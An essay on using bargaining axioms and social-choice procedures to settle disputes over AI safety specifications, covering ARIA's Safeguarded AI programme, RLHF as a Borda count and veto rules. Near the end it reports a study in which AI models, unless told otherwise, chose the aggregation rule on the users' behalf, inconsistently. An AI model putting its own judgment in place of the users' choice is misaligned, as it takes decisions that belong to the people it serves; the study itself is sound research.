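Even when A and B know which of them each rule favours, they might agree on axioms, which are simpler than rules. An axiom is a single property that a rule can have, such as never wasting utility. People who disagree about whether the Nash rule is fairer than maximin may accept the same short list of axioms, and if only one rule satisfies them all, that settles the disagreement. Nash defended his rule this way, and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports weighted sums of utility in a similar way.

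### What each axiom rules out

The least controversial axioms don't help A and B choose. All four rules are Pareto optimal in the running example, and all four satisfy symmetry, which requires equal utilities whenever swapping A and B leaves the problem unchanged. The utilitarian rule can produce a tie in such a problem, but the tie always includes the equal outcome. Scale invariance, which makes the choice of units irrelevant, leaves only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

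These three axioms single out the Nash rule when combined with independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing unchosen options doesn't change the outcome. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch contrasts this axiom with individual monotonicity, which singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when combined with the same three. Under individual monotonicity, a party must not end up with less when new options let it have at least as much as before at every level of the other party's utility and the other's largest possible gain stays the same.

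Two changes to the running example show how these axioms conflict. In the first, the permissive specification becomes impossible. In the second, the parties discover a compromise specification worth (5, 5), so the frontier connects (0, 6), (5, 5) and (9, 1).

| Options | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three specifications | (6, 3) | (5.14, 3.43) | (4, 4) |
| Permissive one removed | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
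| Compromise added | (5, 5) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |

Removing the permissive specification changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky result, as it did with Gauthier's principle, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates independence. The Nash rule violates monotonicity, because adding the compromise leaves A one unit worse off even though the largest possible gains are still 9 and 6 and no option has been removed.

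Nash's proof shows how such mild requirements can determine an exact result. As Nalebuff explains, the proof solves an easy problem and applies the answer to a harder one. For A and B, the easy problem is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 6), which contains the whole feasible set. If we divide A's utilities by 12 and B's by 6, the triangle becomes symmetric, so Pareto optimality and symmetry give each party half of its maximum, which is (6, 3) in the original units. A and B can reach only some of the outcomes in the triangle, but (6, 3) is one of them, so independence requires them to choose it.

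The argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from a smaller set instead. Suppose we measure each party's utility as a fraction of its largest gain and keep only mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4/7, 4/7). This set is symmetric, so each party gets 4/7. Restoring the other outcomes does not raise either party's largest gain, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than 4/7. No other feasible outcome gives both parties at least that much, so the rule must still choose (4/7, 4/7).

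The egalitarian rule satisfies both independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. If A's and B's utilities are comparable, they don't need scale invariance, and they could adopt a stronger kind of monotonicity, under which new options never hurt anyone. Consider only the outcomes that give neither party more than 4. This set is a square, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (4, 4). Adding the remaining outcomes must not hurt either party, and no other outcome gives both at least 4. (This argument and the previous one assume that parties can always throw utility away.)

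The utilitarian rule has its own axioms. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, requires that any outcome a group would choose without lotteries must still be among the best when lotteries are allowed. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both fail this test. If only the strict and permissive specifications were available, the Nash rule would select the permissive one, with a product of 9. With lotteries allowed, it would instead select a 60% chance of the permissive specification and a 40% chance of the strict one, worth (5.4, 3), with a product of 16.2.

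Peitler's requirement, combined with scale invariance and several other axioms, leads to relative utilitarianism. With full independence instead of scale invariance, it leads to the ordinary utilitarian rule. People who think that a lottery can be fairer than any of its results will reject the requirement. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of the satisfaction people get from a public coin toss, which those people's utilities should already include.

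### Arguing backwards from the result

A list of axioms that only one rule satisfies is equivalent to that rule. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, call an axiom forcing if it allows exactly one outcome in every situation, and note that every forcing axiom implies a rule. A party who sees which rule the axioms imply can therefore choose axioms by their results. If A and B have agreed on everything except independence and monotonicity, A should argue for independence, which gives it 6 instead of 5.14, and B should argue for monotonicity.

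If they then discovered the compromise specification, they would have reason to swap sides, even if neither had changed its idea of fairness. A would now get 5 under independence and 6 under monotonicity, while B would get 5 under independence and 4 under monotonicity.

Nalebuff describes a real negotiation in which both sides appealed to equality. His company was negotiating with one 2,000 times its size, which could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together would save $5 million. The larger company wanted $4 million of this, arguing that money mattered so much less to it that it needed a larger share to gain the same utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up $4 million, while the smaller company would give up $1 million, making their sacrifices about equal.

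Suppose a dollar was worth a quarter as much to the larger company as to the smaller one. Equal gains would then give the larger company 80% of the money, and equal sacrifices would give it 20%. Both arguments are consistent, and each company used the one that favoured it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would divide the money evenly, because under scale invariance the division doesn't depend on how much a dollar matters to each company. But treating that as irrelevant is also a substantive position, and both companies argued on the assumption that it was wrong.

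Voting on axioms can also produce a rule that violates those axioms, as Abramowitz and Mattei show for a procedure of the kind proposed by Marie Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss. The procedure puts the axioms in order and, in each case, applies the first one that determines an outcome. Suppose the first axiom requires the group to use either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the next requires it to use maximin. The first axiom settles only the disputes in which those two rules agree, and maximin settles the rest. The group therefore follows a mixed rule that neither axiom permits.

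### What partial agreement achieves

A and B can benefit from agreeing on some axioms even if they never complete the list. For example, they could agree on midpoint domination, which requires each party to get at least half of its largest possible gain. In the running example, this means at least 4.5 for A and 3 for B. It excludes both the utilitarian result, (9, 1), and the maximin result, (4, 4), leaving only the frontier between (4.5, 3.75) and (6, 3). A and B would each give up their favourite rule, and only 1.5 units for A and 0.75 for B would remain in dispute.

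However, Rachmilevitch cites a proof by Hervé Moulin that only the Nash rule satisfies both midpoint domination and independence. If B accepts both axioms, it must accept the Nash rule, which gives B the worst result that midpoint domination allows.

Rachmilevitch also studies a requirement that guarantees each party the same minimum as Anbarci and Yi's procedure, which keeps the outcome between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results. Adding independence then selects the Nash result, and adding monotonicity selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. The choice of the last axiom still determines the outcome, but the requirement limits how much the parties can gain or lose from that choice.

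Axioms also make a party's reasons public, and those reasons apply to later disputes. If A defends (6, 3) by appealing to independence, B can hold A to that axiom when the compromise specification appears and A would rather have (6, 4). A could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why independence mattered in one dispute but not the other. This discourages opportunistic arguments between parties who expect to deal with each other again, though it does little in a one-off dispute.

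### Choosing a rule by its criteria

A group could combine its members' rankings of axioms instead of looking for axioms that everybody accepts. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi proposed two ways to do this for voting rules. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* illustrates both with seven voting rules, six criteria and three voters. The voters rank the criteria, and a Borda count gives each criterion a score.

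Nurmi's first method goes down the resulting list, eliminating the rules that fail each criterion in turn, and stops before it would eliminate all the remaining rules. His second method adds up the scores of the criteria that each rule satisfies. In the example, both methods select the Copeland and Kemeny rules, which compare options in pairs. Each scores 54 under the second method, while the next best rule scores 43 and approval voting scores 22.

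A and B could apply the second method to their four rules. Treating maximin as the egalitarian rule, since disagreement is worth 0 to both parties, the rules satisfy these criteria:

| Rule | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity | Peitler's lottery axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes | No |
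| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose they leave out Peitler's axiom. A ranks independence first, scale invariance second and monotonicity third, while B ranks them in the opposite order. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, every criterion gets 4 points in total. The utilitarian rule, which is A's favourite, then scores 4 and is excluded, while the other three rules tie at 8.

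A now has a reason to put Peitler's axiom on the list. If A ranks it first and B ranks it last, each of the four criteria scores 5 and each of the four rules scores 10. Adding this one criterion restores the complete deadlock, so the parties must also agree on which criteria to include.

They must also agree on how to combine their rankings. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* proves that the rule behind Nurmi's first method is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Some are easy to accept, such as neutrality, which requires the result not to depend on the options' names. Others are harder to judge, such as an axiom under which changes among the least supported criteria never reverse a strict ranking. People could disagree about these axioms for choosing between axioms as well.

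### Which axioms people accept

If nearly everyone accepted the same axioms, these difficulties would matter less. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested which axioms fit the agreements people actually reach. They had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo bargain in pairs over 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. Each pair had five minutes to exchange offers and messages, and both people could check what each would earn from any division. The researchers varied how many eggs a hen laid on each farm, how heavily eggs were taxed, and what each person got without an agreement.

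The results supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. People most often divided the money equally, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted their agreements poorly. In five of the 12 situations, equal division gave one party less than it would have got by refusing, but a significant fraction of pairs chose it. They rarely did so when it cost that party 62% or more of what it would have got by refusing.

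B could cite this in favour of (4, 4). But the participants were dividing money, which both parties could count, whereas A and B would first have to agree on the scale that makes their utilities equal at (4, 4). Many of the agreements also violated midpoint domination, so that axiom, which narrows A and B's dispute, may be less appealing than it seems.

*Inferring Social Preferences over Income Distributions through Axioms* (Hey and Pasca, 2009) reports an experiment in Italy in which 105 participants considered ten principles for distributing €150 among ten people. Five principles favoured equality, including one that prefers whichever distribution gives the lowest earner more, and the other five were their reverses. Participants said which principles they agreed with and which they wanted to apply. The researchers then picked one participant at random and used that person's principles to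 select one of 100 distributions, which set the payments for everybody in the group.

In Hey and Pasca's *On Choosing a Constitution*, participants agreed with about five of the ten principles on average, often including a principle and its reverse, but applied only about 1.5. The first principle they applied was, 60% of the time, one that always selects a single distribution. Participants seem to have wanted principles that give a definite answer, and these are the easiest to judge by their results.

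The wording of a principle strongly affected whether participants agreed with it. Two of the principles favouring inequality were logically equivalent. One said that a distribution improves when €1 moves from one person to a richer one. The other said that a distribution is better if the richest people have a larger share of total income, however many of them one counts. When the person whose principles counted was also one of the ten who would be paid, participants agreed with the first version 20 times out of 150 and with the second 103 times. If people respond so differently to two versions of one principle, their agreement to an axiom is weak evidence that they would accept its consequences.

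Experiments on choice under risk have tested whether people stick to axioms once they see the consequences. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants whether they wanted an axiom to determine their choices between lotteries. The axioms included the independence axiom of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi relied. On average, about 85% accepted an axiom, compared with about 10% for deliberately absurd rules. But those who accepted an axiom violated it in their own choices about as often as those who rejected it. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

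This suggests that people treat many violations as mistakes, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, found otherwise with a different design. They left out the absurd rules, which may have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and chose lotteries in which people might have a reason to violate an axiom, such as avoiding regret. They also let participants reconsider all their choices, not only those that conflicted with an axiom they had accepted. Acceptance ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the axiom. Nearly 70% of the violations that the researchers could clearly classify were intentional.

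The experiment did not include the independence axiom, Harsanyi's most disputed assumption, so it can't show that people deliberately reject it. The results still show that A and B should examine an axiom's consequences in several concrete disputes before committing to it. Doing so makes their agreement more reliable, but each of them also learns which axioms to oppose.

### Letting the preferences pick the rule

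Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, avoid asking people about axioms or rules at all. They study rule-picking rules, which take a set of candidate voting rules and the voters' rankings of the options, and select a voting rule for those rankings. Their own proposal, Aggregation by Consistency, selects the rule whose result would change least if another group of similar voters ranked the same options. Since there is usually only one group, they split it:

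1. Divide the voters into two groups at random.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately.
3. Count how many pairs of options the two results put in a different order, with ties counting as half.
4. Repeat this for many random splits and select the rule with the least disagreement on average.

In their example, one third of the voters rank three options a, b, c, another third rank them a, c, b, and the rest rank them b, c, a. Option a has twice as many first places as b, and c has none, so first places clearly separate the options. Last places are evenly divided, so any difference between the two halves comes from the random split. The method therefore ranks plurality, which counts first places, above veto, which counts last places. The expected disagreement is at most about 1.31 pairs for plurality and at least 1.5 for veto.

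Berker and colleagues prove that their method treats first and last places alike. If every voter's ranking is reversed, it selects the reverse of the rule it selected before, such as veto instead of plurality. It also selects plurality when voters' first places give a clear ranking and everything below them is evenly shuffled. A rule-picking rule that maximises voters' total utility from the result can't single out plurality in that case, because all the scoring rules they consider give the same result and therefore tie.

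The method fails two other tests, and Berker and colleagues prove that the failures are unavoidable. The first test requires that if two groups would separately select the same rule, they also select it together. No rule-picking rule that treats voters equally can pass this test as well as the reversal and shuffling tests. The second test requires the method to always preserve monotonicity, which means that an option never falls in a voting rule's result because voters rank it higher. No rule-picking rule that treats voters equally can pass both this test and the reversal test. Even if every candidate rule is monotonic, raising an option may cause the method to select a different rule that places it lower. The researchers found that both failures were rare in simulated and real data.

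A group that agrees on only some axioms can use them to draw up a shortlist of rules, then let a rule-picking rule choose from it. Any rule-picking rule preserves certain properties that all the shortlisted rules share, such as always ranking one option above another when every voter does. Using one could also make it harder for a powerful member to change the chosen rule for their own benefit, since the group would have a stated reason for its choice.

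Consistency is different from fairness, however. A rule that always returns the same ranking, whatever the voters want, is consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such a rule by requiring candidate rules to treat all options equally, which is a separate principle.

Their test on reviewers' scores for telescope proposals shows the difference more clearly, because three of the formulas resemble the rules that A and B are considering. On a scale from 0, where the two halves produced the same ranking, to 1, where they produced opposite rankings, the ordinary average scored 0.364, the geometric mean 0.369 and the minimum 0.444. These correspond to the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules if disagreement is worth 0. The minimum did worst, probably because it depends on a single score, so it changes a lot when that score moves to the other half. This is a good reason not to judge a proposal by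 its harshest reviewer, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to the worst-off person, whose low utility may be real rather than a measurement error.

The method also needs enough voters to split. If A and B are the only voters, splitting them puts one in each half. Every reasonable voting rule then returns A's ranking for one half and B's for the other, so all the rules are equally inconsistent and the method can't choose between them.

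## Could stakeholders agree on a procedure for merging AI safety specifications?

So far, A and B have compared specifications only by their utilities. A safety specification can also be a mathematical document that a computer uses to check an AI system, as in the original design of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme.

ARIA's design had three main parts. A world model mathematically describes the AI system's surroundings, such as how a power grid and the demand on it behave. A safety specification sets limits on what may happen in that world, for example by capping the probability of serious harm. A verifier checks a proof that the AI system stays within those limits. AI would help write the model and find the proof, but teams of people would audit the model, because a proof based on an inaccurate model wouldn't guarantee that the system stays within the limits in the real world.

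Suppose B wants the probability of a serious accident to be below one in a million, while A would accept one in ten thousand. A proof might show that a system meets A's limit but not B's. A and B would still disagree about which limit to apply, even though both findings would be correct.

Requiring the system to satisfy both specifications doesn't avoid the choice. If every system that meets the strict specification also meets the permissive one, requiring both is the same as choosing the strict one, which gives the parties (0, 6), and requiring at least one is the same as choosing the permissive one, which gives them (9, 1). If A's specification also included a goal that leaves no time for human approval, such as responding within a second, no system could satisfy both specifications, and the parties would get (0, 0).

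### What ARIA asked for and what it funded

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months of research on how society should govern such systems. It wanted to know how representative groups could deliberate about specifications and how to find out which risks the public would accept. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use curves that plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, and ARIA hoped to adapt these to AI.

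For differences that deliberation can't remove, it asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions". One example was a method that combines several parties' lists of states to reach and states to avoid into one way of scoring everything the system might do. Another was an algorithm that explores the Pareto frontier and finds a policy (a complete plan for how the system acts) that carries out a given bargaining solution. This algorithm is useful only after somebody has chosen the solution.

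ARIA funded six teams, two of which work directly on specifications. Markus Brill leads a project on using social choice theory to aggregate safety preferences. Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation is designing deliberative processes for defining formal specifications, according to the foundation's page *Adoption*. The other four projects cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety while preserving privacy.

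ARIA has since cancelled its plan to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine-learning part of the design. In May 2026 it refocused the programme's thesis on verification tools and cybersecurity, and it is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. The new focus may postpone the problem of merging specifications, because people probably disagree less about whether software should resist attack than about how much autonomy an AI system should have over a power grid.

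### From hypothetical agreement to a power to block

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) made an early case for looking for a fair way to choose principles for AI rather than trying to find the correct moral theory. Someone who found the correct theory still couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel considered three alternatives: principles that people already share, such as human rights; principles they would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and principles they select by voting or another form of social choice.

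He thought people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The later veil experiments with an AI assistant give some support to the prediction about gaps, though participants had only two principles to choose from. B could cite both of the tentative principles, but A could accept them too and still think that the intermediate specification, or even the permissive one, leaves enough human control.

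Gabriel found the same difficulty in existing statements of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them. He also noted that voting on principles raises "the prospect of regress". He hoped that public debate would show which proposals work best.

Others took up the social choice approach. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 position paper that ARIA's call cites, argues that social choice theory can help developers combine conflicting feedback. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes disagreement about how AI should behave as unsolvable, but notes that people accept voting as a way to manage other disagreements. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian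 and Procaccia (2024) adapted voting methods to AI policies by measuring the size of a set of policies where an election would count candidates. This lets a group combine people's rankings of policies without putting their utilities on a common scale.

The work closest to A and B's problem is *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which Brill and two other members of his team co-wrote. It examines which options a society should consent to, leaving the final choice among them for later. Each person reports utilities and says which options they find acceptable. Society can withhold consent from an option because too few people accept it, because it harms a minority too much, or because a clearly better option exists.

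To protect minorities, a veto rule lets a group block an option if nobody in the group finds it acceptable and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the available options to it, where s is the size of the group and n is the number of people. With two parties, each can block an option it finds unacceptable if it prefers more than half of the options to that one. A prefers two of the three specifications to the strict one, and B prefers two of the three to the permissive one. If each finds its last choice unacceptable, both block it, and only the intermediate specification remains.

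This result depends on the list of options. Suppose A adds an even more permissive specification, worth (12, 0). B can block it, because B prefers all three others. But B now prefers only two of the four options to the original permissive specification, which is exactly half, so B can no longer block the original. A has made its favourite from the old list available again by proposing something worse for B.

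The parties must also decide what counts as acceptable. B gets 1 from the permissive specification and 0 from no agreement, so it would accept that specification rather than have no system at all. If B honestly says so, it loses the power to block the specification. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of the option. This limits obstruction in a large group, but deciding how far to limit it again means deciding how much protection minorities should have.

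### Who takes part and what happens if talks fail

Before A and B can use any of these methods, somebody must decide that they are the parties. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public, though advocacy groups or regulators might represent people who lack technical knowledge. They put the decision about whether to use AI at all before any decision about how to build it. They also think different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and want a democratic body, perhaps a council advised by experts, to set those weights. Somebody would then also have to choose the council's members and voting rule.

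Counting parties differently can change the result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose B consists of two organisations with identical utilities. If each counts as a party, the Nash product becomes xy², which is 54 at the intermediate specification and reaches its maximum of 64 at (4, 4). The Nash rule then selects (4, 4), the result B wanted from maximin. A would therefore want the two organisations to negotiate as one party, and B would want them to register separately.

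A representative can also misjudge the people it speaks for. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer some option. A model that swapped the two figures would be badly wrong about both groups but would correctly predict that half of the population prefers the option. Parties who claim to speak for the public should therefore show how accurate their figures are for particular groups.

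The running example assumes that nobody deploys a system without an agreement. If A could deploy the permissive specification without B's agreement, the disagreement point would be (9, 1). Any change that helped B would then hurt A, so B would have nothing to offer A. If the law required human approval unless both parties waived it, the disagreement point would be (0, 6), and A would have nothing to offer B.

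Suppose instead that A would lose some customers by deploying alone, making that option worth (5, 0). With (5, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash result moves from (6, 3) to about (7.75, 1.83). But on Binmore's account, it stays at (6, 3) if both parties get nothing while the talks continue, since A already gets more than the 5 it could get by leaving. A regulator's decision on whether A may operate a system during the negotiations could therefore affect the outcome more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

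AI companies today are closer to the case in which each can act alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities ad hoc, with limited justification, and that the thresholds differ even in the kinds of risk they cover. It warns that these differences can lead to a race to the bottom. A company that expects to deploy under its own threshold has little reason to accept a stricter common one, unless it expects others to undercut it or governments to require an agreement.

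### Foreseeing the results

A good world model would let A and B simulate each specification before choosing. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do something similar for trained AI models. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the model's decisions, which lets them calculate how much any model would benefit or harm each person. They can also start from a requirement, such as a limit on the harm to any group, and find a model that meets it.

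Such calculations help the parties avoid specifications that are bad for both, but they also show each party which rule to back. A and B could agree on the procedure first, but one of them might then reject the results. It would be safer to test a procedure on invented disputes in which neither party knows whether it will have the stronger role. The parties would then simulate the real specifications only after adopting the procedure.

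### What the data can support

Some rules also need information that developers don't usually collect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's comparisons to train a model that scores responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, this method ranks responses as a Borda count would. Developers who use it are therefore approximating a Borda count, whether or not they chose the method for that reason.

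Under a Borda count, A's and B's rankings leave the three specifications tied at two points each. If someone adds a slightly worse-worded copy of the strict specification, and both parties rank it just below the original, the strict specification gets four points, the intermediate and permissive ones three each, and the copy two. Adding the copy has therefore made B's favourite win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, but developers must still decide when two responses count as close.

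Egalitarian rules pose a harder problem. In an example from the survey, one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The average is the same, but the Nash product is higher for the first response. If each person makes only one comparison, half will choose each response, just as they might if everyone were indifferent. A developer couldn't tell these cases apart however much of this data they collected, so they couldn't reliably apply the Nash or maximin rule. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference, and a developer could then apply any of these rules.

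Even the utilitarian rule has this problem in a milder form. The chance that someone picks the better response usually doesn't rise in proportion to how much better it is, so two populations can produce the same data while differing in average utility. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also require information about what each response is worth relative to having no system, which a comparison between two responses doesn't provide. A and B should therefore discuss possible rules before they collect the data, or they may not be able to apply some of those rules to it.

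### Letting an AI model choose

The parties might ask an AI model to find a fair compromise. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) reports an August test in which three models recommended one of five options to pairs of users, based on each user's ratings. Each model received 2,000 sets of ratings, half invented and half taken from a database of film ratings, with three versions of the instructions, for a total of 18,000 responses.

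In 1,200 of these sets, the utilitarian and maximin rules selected different options because the option with the largest total was not the one with the highest lower rating. The table covers only these sets.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option when nobody said who should choose the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended an option when users kept that choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
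| Recommended an option when users left the choice to the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the largest total when free to choose, invented ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Chose the largest total when free to choose, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When instructed to leave the choice to the users, the models almost always explained which option each approach would select and asked which approach to use. They usually still made a recommendation when both users had the same favourite, so they were not just refusing to help. Without that instruction, they nearly always made the choice themselves.

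One of Du's cases closely resembles the running example. The users rated one option 1 and 9 and another 4 and 4. When the models weren't told which rule to use, GPT and Qwen recommended the first option and Claude the second. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, so lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. The models didn't have settled rules of their own either, since repeating an identical request changed the recommendation in 8% of GPT's cases, 10% of Qwen's and 20% of Claude's.

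Du's tasks were simple, with two users, one exchange and ratings on a scale the study treats as common to both. The request that left the choice to the model also asked for a brief explanation, which may have affected the results. Still, A and B should not treat a model as a neutral arbitrator. If they know how different models tend to choose, they will argue about which model to ask. It would be safer to use a model to work out what each rule would select and to apply the rule they adopt.

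### A procedure for A and B

A and B could combine several of these ideas in a procedure that doesn't require them to agree on one of the four rules, though every step would involve a value judgement.

1. **Parties and default.** A and B count as one party each, and nobody deploys a system unless both sign. This gives them equal standing however many people each represents, and it treats having no system as an acceptable result of failed talks.
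2. **Fallback.** Both agree that if they can find nothing better, a fair coin will decide between A's favourite specification and B's. The judgement is that each favourite deserves the same chance, however much each party cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under such a rule nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.
3. **List of specifications.** The parties fix the list before running any simulations. They must decide which specifications are too extreme to include.
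4. **Simulation.** Experts from both sides audit the world model and report what each specification would do. They have to decide which consequences matter enough to include, such as accidents, delays or lost jobs.
5. **Search for something better.** The parties look for a mixture of specifications that both prefer to the coin toss. This assumes that their own preferences are the right measure of success, even where the system also affects other people.
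6. **Final choice.** If several mixtures pass, they take the one halfway between the extremes. This treats a concession by A and a concession by B as equal when each is the same fraction of the range that remains.
7. **Verification.** The verifier checks that the system follows the agreed mixture. The parties still have to decide how small a chance of failure is small enough.

The coin toss is worth 4.5 to A and 3.5 to B, the average of (9, 1) and (0, 6). If the system instead follows the intermediate specification for a share q of its tasks and the strict one for the rest, the outcome is worth 6q to A and 6 − 3q to B. A prefers this mixture to the coin toss if q is above 75%, and B does if q is below about 83%. At the midpoint, q is about 79%, and the mixture is worth 4.75 to A and 3.625 to B.

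They can find this range without revealing their utilities. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies algorithms that propose mixtures, ask each stakeholder only whether they accept, and either find a mixture everyone accepts or establish that none exists. Its example mixture sends 90% of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a safer one. Either party could falsely reject a mixture to get a better one, but the coin toss limits how much is at stake.

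Once A and B have accepted the coin toss as their fallback, the choice of rule matters much less. Among the efficient outcomes that leave neither worse off than the toss, the utilitarian rule selects (5, 3.5) and maximin selects (4.5, 3.75). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, measured from the toss, both select the point halfway between these two. The choice of rule now changes A's payoff by at most half a unit, compared with the five-unit difference between (4, 4) and (9, 1).

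Most of the disagreement is now about the coin toss. A follower of Harsanyi would object that the final result totals only 8.375 when 10 is possible, and a defender of maximin would object that B gets less than 4. The limits on extreme specifications matter as much as the coin toss, because A has reason to tamper with the list. If A could add the specification worth (12, 0) and name it as its favourite, the coin toss would be worth (6, 3), and no mixture would be better for both.

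If A held to the Nash rule and B to maximin, the methods for cooperating without a shared rule would give them (4, 3) at best, so both would do better with the coin toss and the search that follows. But each might still hold out for its own rule, especially if it thought the other was in a hurry. They are more likely to accept the procedure before they know their roles, or when a regulator will not let either deploy alone.

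Mixing specifications at random averages out well over many small tasks, but a single disaster under the intermediate specification could outweigh everything else. A and B could instead apply the strict specification to the tasks B fears most and the intermediate one to the rest. This might be better for both than any random mixture, because B probably cares most about a few dangerous tasks while A cares about speed on the many routine ones.
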